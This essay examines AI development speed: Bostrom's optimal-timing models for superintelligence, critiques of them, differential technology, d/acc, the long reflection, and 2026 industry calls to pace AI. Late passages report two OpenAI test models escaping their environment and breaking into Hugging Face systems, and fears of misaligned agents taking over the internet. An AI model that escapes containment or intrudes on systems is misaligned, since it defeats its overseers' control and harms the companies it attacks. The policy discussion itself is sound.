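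To choose, she needs something more. She may be ill and need the hospital at the end of the line, or she may expect a phone call about the bridge. People who argue from ignorance about technology also rely on something more, although they don't always mention it. Those who want caution usually assume that present life is tolerable and that a bad mistake would be permanent. Those who want to hurry usually assume that people are dying for lack of the technology. These are claims about the world, and people can examine them. (The precautionary and proactionary principles mostly settle which side has to bring the evidence.)

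### Paying to find out

In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and independently Claude Henry, analysed irreversible decisions. A government that floods a valley to make a reservoir cannot get the valley back, but one that waits can still flood it next year, when it may know more about how much water the region needs. Waiting therefore has an additional value, which economists call option value. Even a planner who doesn't mind risk and cares only about average results should count it.

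Suppose that launching some new technology is worth +100 with probability 0.6 and −100 with probability 0.4. Launching now is worth

0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 100 = 20.

That is more than nothing, so someone who compares only "now" with "never" would launch. But suppose that people could first spend a year on a study that costs 5 and reveals the truth. They would then launch in the good case and stay at home in the bad one, which is worth

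0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × 0 − 5 = 55.

Waiting is better here because a bad launch is permanent, people learn something from the study, and a year's delay loses little. If any of these conditions doesn't hold, launching now can be better.

If people could undo a bad launch for a total loss of 10, launching now would be worth 0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 10 = 56, slightly more than waiting. A study can also be wrong. If it gives the right answer only with probability *q*, and people follow it, waiting is worth

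0.6 × *q* × 100 − 0.4 × (1 − *q*) × 100 − 5 = 100*q* − 45,

which is more than 20 only if *q* is above 0.65. A study that is right 60 per cent of the time is worse than no study. Even a perfect study saves people only the 40 they would lose on average from bad launches, so it isn't worth having if the delay costs more than that.

A superintelligence that might kill everyone clearly meets the condition about permanence. The other two are harder to judge, so option value does not always favour caution. People learn nothing just by waiting, and they may be able to learn some things only by building the machine, just as doctors could not have studied the side effects of X-rays before X-rays existed. Delay can also be irreversible. A patient who dies while the risks are being studied will never benefit from the machine, and a laboratory that waits may lose its choice because a rival launches first.

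### A decade against a billion years

How bad a delay is depends on whose losses count. In *Astronomical waste*, Bostrom (2003) considered a loss that most people ignore, the lives that never happen because technology arrives later. Very advanced technology could support an enormous number of happy people in the part of the universe that humans can reach, and each year of delay means that the people who could have lived in that year never will. Bostrom argued that utilitarians, who want the total amount of happiness to be as large as possible, should still maximise the probability that people settle the universe at all, rather than develop technology as fast as possible.

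Suppose that a civilisation could flourish for a billion years. A delay of ten million years would take away 1 per cent of that time, and so, on average, would an extra 1 per cent chance of extinction at the start. A ten-year delay would take away only a hundred-millionth of the billion years, so the delay is worthwhile if it reduces the risk of extinction by more than one in a hundred million.

This calculation assumes that nothing else threatens the civilisation while it waits. If other dangers carried a 0.1 per cent risk of extinction each year, waiting ten years would reduce the expected future by about 1 per cent, and only a real improvement in safety would justify that loss. The argument also gives people who may never exist as much weight as people who are alive. Someone with a person-affecting view judges an outcome by how it affects those who exist or will exist anyway. To them a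 decade matters a great deal, because hundreds of millions of people will die in it. Bostrom wrote in 2003 that utilitarians with this view should accept "a modified version" of his conclusion, and in 2026 he published a paper that shows how large the modification can be.

### Growth that kills and growth that protects

Economists have looked at a less extreme version of the choice, in which AI makes people richer but might also kill them all. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024), Charles Jones asked how long a society should run an AI that speeds up growth and carries the same risk of extinction every year. According to Bostrom's summary in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the answer depends very strongly on how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer.

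Suppose, for example, that the AI makes incomes grow by 10 per cent a year and has a 1 per cent chance of killing everyone each year. Let *v* be the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Running the AI for another year raises all future consumption by a tenth, which is worth 0.1, but carries a 1 per cent chance of losing all future life, an expected loss of 0.01 × *v*. The gain is larger than the loss while *v* is below 10, so people should run the AI until *v* reaches 10 and then switch it off.

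Suppose that *v* starts at 6. It rises as people get richer, because another 10 per cent of consumption matters less compared with staying alive. If every doubling of income is worth as much as the one before, *v* reaches 10 after 40 years. People are then about 55 times richer, but they have accepted a one-in-three chance of extinction. If every doubling is worth only half as much as the one before, *v* reaches 10 after about four and a half years, and the total risk is about 4 per cent. Two people who agree about what the machine will do can therefore disagree about whether to run it for decades or for a few years, because they differ on how quickly extra income loses its value.

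Bostrom adds that people in Jones's model should tolerate much more risk if the AI also lowers the death rate. They would then be risking years of life to gain more years, and extra years may not lose their value as quickly as extra luxuries. For example, if an AI would double everyone's remaining years, a person who wants as many years as possible should accept any risk of death below 50 per cent, however rich she is.

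Leopold Aschenbrenner argued in *Existential Risk and Growth* (2020), later revised with Philip Trammell, that faster growth can make people safer in the long run. He suggested that humanity may be in a "time of perils", when it is advanced enough to build doomsday weapons but not yet rich enough to spend much on protection. Richer people are willing to give up more consumption for safety, so faster growth might end this period sooner.

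Suppose the dangerous period would last 100 years, with a 0.5 per cent risk of extinction each year. The chance of surviving it is 0.995¹⁰⁰, or about 61 per cent. If people grow rich twice as fast, the period lasts only 50 years. Even if faster growth raises the yearly risk to 0.8 per cent, the chance of survival improves to 0.992⁵⁰, or about 67 per cent. If it raises the yearly risk to 1 per cent, the chance of survival is no better than before, and at any higher yearly risk it is worse.

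Faster growth therefore helps if the danger comes from *living* for a long time with dangerous technology, as people have lived with nuclear weapons since 1945. It doesn't help if the danger comes from *inventing* things, because people still face the same inventions, with less time to prepare for each. The argument for faster growth also depends on people spending their new wealth on safety.

In a 2021 model by Damon Binder, a civilisation faces a background risk every year until it launches a superintelligence, and a single large risk when it does. Safety research reduces the launch risk. The civilisation should wait as long as another year of research would raise the chance of a successful launch by a proportion greater than the yearly background risk. If a year's work would raise that chance from 80 to 82 per cent, a proportional gain of 2.5 per cent, and the background risk is 1 per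 cent a year, it should wait. When the gain has shrunk to 1 per cent, it should launch.

### Surgery for a fatal condition

In his 2026 paper, Bostrom weighs similar considerations but treats ordinary death as the main danger of waiting. He takes the person-affecting view throughout. He excludes everything he calls "arcane", such as the idea that we live in a simulation, and leaves the interests of future generations for later work.

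Bostrom compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease, and building superintelligence to a risky operation. The operation might kill the patient today, but without it the disease will kill him before long. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares called their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and Bostrom replies that everyone will also die if nobody builds it. He disagrees with critics who compare AI development to Russian roulette, because someone who refuses to play Russian roulette is safe, whereas about 170,000 people die every day without superintelligence.

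In the simplest version of the argument, the average person has 40 years left. A successful superintelligence would keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old in a rich country, whose chance of dying in a given year is about 0.07 per cent. At that rate people would live for about 1,400 years on average. If *x* is the probability that the launch kills everyone, launching raises life expectancy when

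(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

that is, when *x* is below about 97 per cent.

This number depends on the assumptions behind it. If superintelligence would give people 60 years instead of 40, the limit falls to 33 per cent. It also falls if people care less about the distant future. At a discount rate of 3 per cent a year, which Bostrom uses in several of his models, 40 expected years count as about 18.2 and 1,400 as about 32.6, so the limit is 1 − 18.2/32.6, or 44 per cent. If life after the launch were also twice as good, the limit would rise to 72 per cent.

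### How long would the patient wait?

A patient may prefer to wait for a better surgeon. Bostrom therefore lets safety research reduce the risk of the launch by a constant proportion each year, while people go on dying at a constant rate. Let *m*₀ be the yearly death rate before the launch (1/40, or 0.025), *m*₁ the rate afterwards (1/1,400, or about 0.0007) and *r* the rate at which research reduces the risk. His formula for the best date amounts to a simple rule, which is to launch as soon as the risk has fallen to

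*p* = (*m*₀ − *m*₁) / (*m*₀ + *r*).

If the risk falls by 10 per cent a year, *r* is about 0.105 and *p* is about 0.19. People should then launch when there is still a 19 per cent chance that everyone will die, because another year of waiting would kill more of them, on average, than another year of research would save. Other rates of progress give these results:

| Yearly fall in risk | Launch when risk reaches | Delay if risk starts at 20% | Delay if it starts at 50% | Delay if it starts at 95% |
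|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69% | none | none | 31.4 years |
| 10% | 19% | 8 months | 9.4 years | 15.5 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.8 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 2.0 years |

(Bostrom's own table has 14.3 years where this one has 31.4. A reader who recalculated it found the mistake.)

The best delay is usually longest when research reduces the risk at a moderate pace, because rapid progress makes a long wait unnecessary and very slow progress makes it nearly useless. Bostrom concludes that the best delay is typically a few years at most, unless the initial risk is very high and progress is slow. But launching after a short delay isn't necessarily safe. If research reduces the risk by only 1 per cent a year, people following the rule would launch with a 69 per cent chance of killing everyone.

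Bostrom also considers people who dislike gambling with their lives. Few would toss a coin to either double their remaining years or die at once. He assumes mild risk aversion, based on health economics, 3 per cent discounting and a life after the launch that is twice as good. If the risk starts at 50 per cent or more and falls by 10 per cent a year, even these more cautious people would launch once it reached about 21 per cent.

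One of his simplifications strongly favours haste. He assumes a constant death rate of 1/40, which means that 2.5 per cent of people die in the first year of waiting. In reality, 170,000 deaths a day is about 62 million a year, or roughly 0.76 per cent of the world's population. Most people with 40 years left have a low risk of dying this year and a much higher risk in 40 years' time. With a death rate of 0.76 per cent, the same rule means waiting until the risk falls to about 6 per cent. If the risk starts at 20 per cent and falls by 10 per cent a year, this takes about 11 years instead of 8 months. The true wait would be a little shorter, because the death rate of today's population would rise as it aged, but it would still be much longer than 8 months.

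The best launch date differs from person to person. If the risk falls by 10 per cent a year, the rule implies that someone with 10 years left should launch once the risk has fallen to 48 per cent, and someone with 60 years left should wait until it has fallen to 13 per cent. Bostrom notes that the old, the sick and the poor generally gain more from an early launch and have less to lose. Anyone who gives extra weight to the interests of the worst off should therefore want superintelligence sooner than the date that is best on average. Bostrom thinks the objection that people have had their fair share of life by about seventy confuses age with the illness and loneliness that now come with it.

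### "Swift to harbor, slow to berth"

In the models so far, a year of safety research is equally useful whenever it happens. Bostrom thinks this is unrealistic, because researchers can learn far more from the actual machine than from guesses about it. He therefore divides the time before launch into a first phase, when nobody can yet build the machine, and a second, when somebody could switch it on but chooses to wait.

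In one of his scenarios the risk falls by 70 per cent a year for the first 0.3 years of the second phase, by 25 per cent over the next year, by 5 per cent a year for another five years and by 2 per cent a year after that. The first 16 months cut the risk almost in half (0.3^0.3 × 0.75 is about 0.52), but the next five years bring it down only to about 40 per cent of its original level. If the risk starts at 50 per cent, the best pause lasts for those 16 months, and people then launch at a risk of about 26 per cent.

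Bostrom's model gives a reason to hurry until the machine exists and then a reason to wait before launching it. If the machine is five years away and the initial risk is 20 per cent, the best course in the model is to skip the five years if possible, pause for 16 months once the machine exists, and then launch. Bostrom calls this "swift to harbor, slow to berth". The advice depends on the burst of safety progress at the end, for which he gives a plausible reason but no measurements. It also depends on people being able to stop at that point, when the machine is most valuable and rivals may be close behind.

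A pause is more useful if people can change its length in response to what they learn. In another model, nobody knows how dangerous the machine is. People test it repeatedly, and a machine with a risk *r* of causing a catastrophe fails each test with probability *r*. As in the reservoir case, the best plan is to decide when to launch based on what they learn instead of fixing a date in advance. The tests are weak, since a machine with a 20 per cent risk would pass three in a row about half the time, but they still help. In one scenario, people who test wait for 3.0 years on average instead of 1.5, and the average risk at launch falls from 15.1 to 11.5 per cent. In another, reassuring results let them launch about two years sooner, at a slightly higher risk.

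Bostrom warns that, in practice, governments might impose a pause too early, work might move to the military or to less careful countries, and a short pause might become permanent. He says his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy.

### Whose wishes count?

In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström objects that Bostrom considers only people who are alive today, a surprising restriction from a writer who helped make the far future a subject of moral philosophy. Häggström calls the disclaimer announcing this restriction a "kind of deniability clause" that lets Bostrom publish an argument for speed and, when people are appalled, reply that he was only working out what one moral view implies.

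Bostrom gave a similar reply in the LessWrong discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. He wrote that he would not argue that the person-affecting view is correct, but that it might be one part of a more complicated view, and that it is useful to study one part at a time. This is a common practice in philosophy, and there is nothing wrong with it. But the paper's conclusion calls surgery "the appropriate analogy" without adding that this holds only if future generations don't count. A hurried reader could easily take the conclusion as advice.

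The comparison with surgery also leaves out consent, which a patient gives before the operation. Häggström thinks that nobody should launch a superintelligence without the informed consent of at least a solid majority of the world's population, and he finds it shocking that Bostrom does not mention consent. Jan Kulveit, a commenter on LessWrong, similarly complained that the paper treats the decision as one for a utilitarian planner. Bostrom answered that a doctor can calculate a patient's chances without claiming the right to decide for him. That is true, but a patient who agrees to surgery risks only his own life, whereas a superintelligence could kill people who never agreed to its launch.

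People may also want things that the models don't count. Kulveit mentioned wanting one's children to be happy and the world not to end. Bostrom had thought that love between family members roughly cancels out, because old people who would benefit from haste care about their grandchildren, and young people who would benefit from delay care about their grandparents. But a wish for humanity to continue does not cancel out. Bostrom accepted that it belongs in an analysis of extinction risk, which he had set aside.

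The commenters disagreed about how strong this wish is. One pointed to falling birth rates and to a survey in which people who were asked directly did not find human extinction uniquely bad. Another was sure that almost any politician would be horrified to hear that everyone had become infertile, even if everyone now alive could expect a happy life. People without children may still hope that others have them, and none of this measures how many years people would give up so that others could live after them.

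Even a weak wish of this kind makes a large difference. One reader took Bostrom's model with a 20 per cent risk of extinction that falls by 10 per cent a year. The selfish choice is to wait 8 months, which gives people a life expectancy of 1,120 years. If they would give up a tenth of that for the sake of future generations, leaving 1,008 years, they could wait 11 years. The longer wait would reduce the chance of extinction from about 19 to about 6 per cent, but in the model about a quarter of the people now alive would die during it.

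Another reader imagined earlier generations following the same reasoning. Suppose that people in the year 1000 had been offered a 5 per cent chance of living for 1,400 years and a 95 per cent chance of immediate extinction. Accepting would have given them an average of 70 years (0.05 × 1,400), far more than they had left, but they would probably have died and nobody would have been born since. Anyone who is glad that they never had this offer cares about more than the people alive when a decision is made.

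A related objection concerns what the probability of disaster measures. Bostrom mentions in a footnote that it can stand for the expected share of humanity that dies. In the simplest model, a 97 per cent chance that everyone dies is therefore as good as certain death for 97 per cent of people and very long lives for the rest. The reader who noticed this expected most people to find the second bargain monstrous, and thought the first one worse because it would probably leave no survivors to rebuild. Bostrom replied that the simple model only calculates life expectancy and does not make such a risk acceptable. He added that actively killing people may differ morally from allowing technology to develop, and that a lottery with a few lucky survivors is very unequal. These are good replies, but they appeal to moral considerations that the simple model leaves out, which was the critics' complaint.

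### Other ways to live longer and worse things than death

The worst result in Bostrom's models is that everyone dies. Several readers thought that misused or badly designed superintelligence could do worse, for instance by letting a few powerful people keep everyone else in servitude forever. Such outcomes can change the answer even if they are unlikely. If 1,400 years of servitude would be as bad as 1,400 years of healthy life would be good, a launch equally likely to bring either would be worth nothing on average, and people would do better to keep their 40 years.

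In the models, superintelligence also appears to be the only way to avoid an early death. This strengthens the case against waiting, because people who had another way to live longer would be in less of a hurry. Bostrom examines what would happen if medicine reduced the death rate before the launch. In the scenario with a 50 per cent risk, the best pause grows from 16 months to 6.3 years, and to 14.9 years for people who discount the future by only 1.5 per cent a year. One reader complained that he never estimates how likely such a breakthrough is. Bostrom answered that research on ageing has been slow so far, but that AI short of superintelligence might speed it up, which he considered another reason to pause as late as possible.

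Other readers mentioned cryonics, the freezing of people after death in the hope of reviving them later. Bostrom thought there was a fair chance that present methods already preserve people well enough, but very few people sign up. If cryonics worked and became common, people who died during a delay might still be revived, and there would be much less reason to hurry.

### Which inputs decide the answer?

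The disagreement about speed depends on a few inputs. The table starts from Bostrom's model, with a 20 per cent risk that falls by 10 per cent a year, and then changes one or more assumptions at a time. The last row uses Binder's rule.

| Assumption | Best delay |
|---|---|
| No change | 8 months |
| Risk starts at 5% | none |
| Risk starts at 50% | 9.4 years |
| People discount the future by 3% a year | 2.6 years |
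| They also expect life to be twice as good afterwards | none |
| They are also mildly averse to risk | 1.1 years |
| 0.76% of people die each year, instead of 2.5% | about 11 years |
| People give up a tenth of their life expectancy for later generations | 11 years |
| Only humanity's survival counts, and other dangers carry a 0.1% risk of extinction each year | about 29 years |

Some of these inputs are facts that people could investigate, such as the death rate, and others are values, such as how much weight to give to people who have not been born. The starting risk and the rate of safety progress are also facts, but nobody knows them, and experts' estimates of the risk differ widely. Much of the disagreement between Bostrom and his critics is about values, so they could agree about every probability and still choose different dates.

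All these models need probabilities, which someone who thinks the future is strictly unknowable cannot supply. Treating every possibility as equally likely doesn't help, because the answer still depends on how the possibilities are listed. In Bostrom's model with safety tests, the risk is equally likely to be 1, 5, 20, 50, 80, 95 or 99 per cent, which averages 50 per cent. If he had added 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001 per cent to the list, the average would have been 35 per cent.

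Binder's rule and *Astronomical Waste* both depend on knowing how much safer a delay would make the launch. Option value doesn't avoid this problem. In the example with the study, waiting is worthwhile only if the study is right more than 65 per cent of the time. If nothing can reveal what lies behind Vinge's "opaque wall", the study is no better than tossing a coin, and people who wait lose 5 and gain nothing.

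But people don't need exact probabilities to decide whether to wait. Suppose someone is sure only that the risk is between 30 and 90 per cent and that research reduces it by about 10 per cent a year. Bostrom's basic model then gives a delay of between four and a half and 15 years, so she should wait, though she can't say exactly how long. If she is sure only that the risk is between 5 and 90 per cent, the same model gives anything from launching today to waiting 15 years.

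## Can technological change be steered when its end is unknown?

Unlike the passenger on the windowless train, who could only change its speed, people can also influence which technologies are developed first and which choices stay open. Several writers have proposed doing so without first agreeing on a destination. All of these proposals require some prediction, but some of the predictions are much easier to make than others.

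### Changing the order of arrival

In his 2002 paper, Bostrom doubted that anyone could permanently stop a technology with large commercial potential. He thought people could still affect how quickly different technologies develop, and therefore which ones come first. His policy of differential technological development relies on this influence to develop protective technologies before dangerous ones.

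In *Differential technology development* (2022), Sandbrink and colleagues turned the idea into a principle for governments and pointed out that climate policy already works this way. Governments support low-emission technologies as substitutes for coal and oil without needing to know what the economy of 2100 will look like.

Suppose a method for engineering deadly viruses will be widely available in ten years, but a way to make a vaccine against any new virus within weeks will take fourteen. People will have no good defence for four years. If the risk of a catastrophic release is 2 per cent a year during that time, the total risk is 1 − 0.98⁴, or about 7.8 per cent. If extra money makes the vaccine method available three years sooner, the gap lasts one year and the risk is 2 per cent. Doubling the speed of all biological research would also help in this example, because the gap would shrink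 to two years and the risk to about 4 per cent. But the dangerous method would then arrive in five years, which leaves less time for every other precaution.

The planner does not need to know the dates. Getting the vaccines three years sooner removes three years of danger whether the viruses become possible in 2036 or 2056, provided the vaccines would otherwise have arrived at least three years after the viruses became possible. If the vaccines would have come first anyway, they still protect people from natural epidemics. But she needs to know whether vaccine research reduces the danger overall. It probably does, but researchers who want to test a vaccine against a future virus may be tempted to make the virus.

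The policy is harder to apply to an AI that finds flaws in software, because people who repair programs and people who break into them both want it. Suppose that a popular program has 100 flaws and the AI can find 90 of them. If the program's makers use the AI first and every customer installs the repairs, attackers who get the same AI later will find no flaws they can still exploit. But if 30 per cent of customers never install the repairs, their copies will still have all 90 flaws, which attackers can now find easily.

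A policy of speeding up defence doesn't settle whether to build this AI. It does support giving the AI first to the people who repair software, but that works only until somebody else builds one. Research on making AI follow instructions raises a similar problem, because it makes AI both safer and easier to sell, and so may bring more powerful AI sooner. The policy therefore works best for technologies with a narrow purpose, unlike AI, which is useful for nearly everything.

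### Accelerating defence

In November 2023, Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, wrote *My techno-optimism*, a 10,000-word essay that Fortune (2023) described as a response to Andreessen's manifesto. Buterin agreed that delaying technology does great harm, but he thought AI was fundamentally different from other inventions and called for unusual care. He called his position d/acc, a variation on e/acc in which the *d* can stand for "defensive", "decentralised", "democratic" or "differential".

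Buterin also worried about who would steer technology. Unchained reports that he complained that both the people who want to race ahead and the people who want to stop had too many plans that give a small group "extreme and opaque power". He preferred technologies that make defence easier than attack, because people who can defend themselves have less need of a powerful protector. His example was Switzerland, whose mountains helped its people stay independent. Better air filters, secure software and fast vaccines might give everyone similar protection.

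Nielsen (2023), the physicist who told Vinge in 1998 that some futures can be ruled out, remarked in *Notes on Vitalik Buterin's techno-optimism* that Buterin's stance can't be reduced to "stop", "slow down" or "go faster". The stance depends on a forecast that defence can win if enough people work on it. This is plausible for germs and computer viruses, but nobody knows whether it is true of a superintelligence, which Buterin discussed separately.

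In *A Year in Review of Decentralized Accelerationism and Artificial Intelligence*, published in January, Buterin (2025) considered an emergency brake for use if making companies legally liable for harm was not enough. Governments could prepare to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for a year or two. The most powerful chips would stop working unless several international bodies approved them every week. Each approval would cover all of the chips or none, so that nobody could exempt a favourite company.

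This is an ingenious answer to the fear of control by a small group, but a few officials would still have to decide when to withhold approval, and they would need some reason to think the critical year had come. An accelerationist who wants such a brake evidently doubts that defence will always keep up.

### Keeping good futures within reach

The philosopher Toby Ord proposed a longer delay in *The Precipice* (2020). He thought humanity should first reduce existential risk and keep it low. People could then take as long as they needed, perhaps centuries, to work out what kind of future would be best, and do nothing irreversible until they had. Ord called this period the long reflection.

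William MacAskill, a philosopher who has worked closely with Ord, also thinks that nobody can yet describe the best future. He recommends aiming for what he calls "viatopia", a state from which society can still find its way to a very good future. Similarly, a family that hasn't decided where to emigrate can still save money, learn English and renew its passports. People who disagree about the ideal society may agree that it would help to survive, hear many moral views, spread power widely and be able to revise decisions.

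Bostrom had proposed a related rule, "maxipok", in *Existential Risk*, which is to maximise the chance of avoiding an existential catastrophe. The rule doesn't specify which of the other possible outcomes to aim for.

Ord and MacAskill both want to prevent lock-in, a state of the world that is very hard to change once reached. A cruel government with a 2 per cent chance of falling each year has about an even chance of lasting 34 years. If it could reduce the yearly chance to 0.001 per cent, it would have an even chance of lasting 69,000 years. No government has ever managed this, partly because rulers die and soldiers sometimes refuse to shoot. Advanced AI could remove both obstacles, since a machine can keep the same instructions for ever and pass exact copies to its replacements.

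Well-meaning people could cause lock-in too. If the most powerful governments of 1700 had been able to make their values permanent, slavery might still be legal almost everywhere.

Preventing lock-in may require a power strong enough to cause it. Robin Hanson made this objection to the long reflection in 2021, arguing that stopping everyone from doing anything irreversible for centuries would require something like a world government, which might never give up its control. Buterin would presumably object for the same reason. A weaker version, in which countries agree to ban only a few irreversible acts, avoids much of this danger but leaves more ways for things to go wrong.

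Keeping options open is also a choice with winners and losers. Suppose an agreement forbids radical changes to the human mind for 200 years while people reflect. A healthy landowner who likes the world as it is loses little, but an Extropian who wants to become posthuman loses what she cares about most, because she will die before the ban ends. If the agreement also slows medicine, sick people lose even more, because it closes off their options.

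This means that supporters can't present the long reflection as neutral between different ideals. They put the interests of later generations ahead of some of the wishes of people alive now, and they should defend that choice directly. This doesn't refute the proposal, because racing ahead also harms some people and, in the worst case, everyone.

Both philosophers also assume that people can recognise an irreversible step before taking it. It is easy to see that extinction would be irreversible, but much harder to tell with gradual changes. The engineers who connected a few university computers in 1969 had little reason to think that, fifty years later, banks and hospitals would stop working without the network.

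### A request for brakes

In July 2026, two AI models that OpenAI was testing escaped from their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The following week, over a thousand employees of leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), an open letter about the possibility that AI would soon do most AI research. "Frontier" is the industry's word for the most capable models. The signatories included OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei.

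In an open letter, employees of frontier AI labs asked the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. They explained that companies and countries are under too much competitive pressure to slow down alone. The blogger Mowshowitz stressed in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace* that they did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

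The signatories claimed little knowledge of where AI leads. They wrote that it was hard to predict how much automated research would speed up progress, but that there was "a real risk" of losing the ability to understand or control the results. Stephanie Chan, a Google researcher, added that progress kept surprising her however often she updated her predictions. The signatories' modest request is consistent with this uncertainty, because someone can want a safeguard without predicting that it will be needed.

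It also allowed people who disagreed about what to do next to sign. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* reports that Danny Sawyer of Google signed because he preferred having a plan to reacting in a panic, even though he thought deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good.

*Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (Gold, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic welcomed the letter. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in a podcast interview that it might be necessary to pace development so that society had time to "harden" against the new capabilities.

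### Amodei's three steps and the replies

By September, Amodei wanted to slow down now. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gave two reasons. AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer because it was helping to build its successors, and the attack on Hugging Face had shown what a large group of misaligned agents might do. He proposed three steps:

- Each company gives outside evaluators the kind of access its own employees have. Bank supervisors sometimes work inside banks in this way.
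- Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of unchecked progress, with help from governments.
- Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone can verify them.

Anthropic committed itself to the first step at once. The other two depend on other people.

Amodei claimed to foresee much more than the letter did. He thought AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. He also worried that within six to twelve months a group of agents like the one in July could take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. He believed an extra year or two before AI reached critical levels would greatly reduce the danger if researchers used the time well.

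He had seen little sense in the calls for a pause in 2023, because slowing down to study the models of that time would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thought current models, however, could teach researchers a great deal. This is close to Bostrom's reason for waiting late rather than early, and it has the same weakness, since nobody has measured how much safer the extra year would make us.

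Altman replied, "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier," according to Republic World's *'I Love Technology but I Love People More'*. Meta's head, Mark Zuckerberg, implied that the industry as a whole did not need to slow down and noted that Meta had delayed its Muse model over safety and security concerns, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026). His position assumes that a company can recognise a dangerous model in time and will then hold it back even if its rivals don't hold back theirs. The letter's signatories doubted the second assumption.

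President Trump said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", and on 29 September he vowed never to "stifle" AI, according to the Associated Press's *Trump vows to never ‘stifle’ AI as leading executives urge caution* (2026). Refusing to slow down is also a bet on the future. It makes sense if the danger is small, if the country can deal with it without slowing down, or if losing the race to China would be worse.

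On the same day, Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board, but it is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court. Amodei later wrote that the steps proposed in the accord were similar to his first one. Better inspection may later make it possible to limit speed, but it doesn't slow anyone down by itself.

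Some observers questioned the companies' motives. Albergotti (2026), in *Pacing the frontier is more about business models than AI models*, suggested that spending billions on a race to build the biggest models might not be the best sales pitch. A policy that suits a company can still be right, but the motive matters more while the policy is voluntary, because a company that slows down for convenience may speed up again when its interests change. In early November, ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reported a claim that Anthropic was developing its systems twice as fast as the year before.

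### A waiting period and a cap

On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed pre-training its next model from November until at least January. Pre-training is the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of data. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Amodei said no security incident had prompted the delay. Smaller research projects continued. The pause came just after Anthropic had raised $81.3 billion by selling shares to the public, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026).

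The essay that accompanied the announcement proposed a law with five elements. Three are risk assessments, independent testing and evaluators inside the companies. The fourth is a waiting period of 60 to 90 days, which regulators could extend, before a company may use a much more capable model to improve the next one. The fifth would let regulators block a model whose safeguards fall short of the standard for its capability level. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that Anthropic was already trying out a 14-day version of the waiting period, during which it may use a new model for safety research.

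The waiting period is interesting because it doesn't require anyone to know which model will be the dangerous one. Suppose that the first generation of self-improving AI takes 12 months to build the next, that generation takes 6 months, the one after that takes 3, and so on. As in Yudkowsky's old calculation, the total never exceeds a fixed limit, here

12 + 6 + 3 + 1½ + … = 24 months.

With a wait of 90 days after each generation, ten generations take about 54 months, and there can be no more than about four a year, however capable the machines become. With a wait of 14 days, the first ten take less than 29 months, and after that there could be as many as 26 a year. The 90-day wait therefore prevents the explosion in this calculation, while the 14-day wait mostly tests whether a company can keep to such a rule. Both rules need a definition of a "much more capable" model, or companies could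 advance in many steps that are each too small to count.

A few hours later, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* presents this as a way to keep people in control while continuing to build smarter AI. The limits could rise as safety methods improved and people became more capable, and companies would have to show that their safeguards were good enough before passing each threshold. According to Mint's *‘People must remain in control of future’*, the two argued that even perfectly aligned AI might be beyond control if it were "vastly beyond our understanding".

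Vinge said something similar in 1993, but he did not expect anyone to be able to stop where human understanding ends. Altman's position has also changed greatly since his 2017 remark that the merging of people and machines "probably cannot be stopped". "I love technology, and I love technological acceleration, but I love people more," he wrote in an X post reproduced in NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026).

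A limit needs a scale. OpenAI suggested perplexity, together with other tests. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. If a model gives the words that actually come next the probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂, … *p*ₙ, its perplexity is

(*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ)^(−1/*n*).

A model that always gives the right word a probability of ¼ has a perplexity of 4, as if it were choosing among four equally likely words. Lower is better. Perplexity is useful for comparing models on the same text, but much less useful for comparing models with people, because Buck Shlegeris and colleagues found in 2022 that even fairly small language models, which are not superintelligent, were better than people at predicting the next word.

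Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, notes that the proposal doesn't set the first limit and leaves open who would check compliance and what would happen to a company that broke the rules. OpenAI did suggest basing the first limit on whether people can still monitor what the models do. This may be more useful than the perplexity score, because people can only correct behaviour they can see.

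The two companies also make different claims about the future. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, rejected the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster, and wrote that the right choices could make the risks "very small". Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agreed that choices matter but objected that Amodei asserts this conclusion more than he argues for it. The objection is important because if care cannot make a superintelligence safe, an extra six weeks will only postpone the disaster. OpenAI's claim is more pessimistic in one respect, because it implies that some machines would be too capable to control however well people built them.

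People can agree on the pace of technological change and still want different outcomes. Lotz mentions a colleague's report that some Anthropic employees expect humanity to hand over authority safely to superintelligent systems. Others strongly disagree, and Amodei rejected the idea that people should surrender their free will to AI. Another year of safety research could help both those who want a careful handover and those who want permanent human control, but they will eventually have to settle their disagreement.

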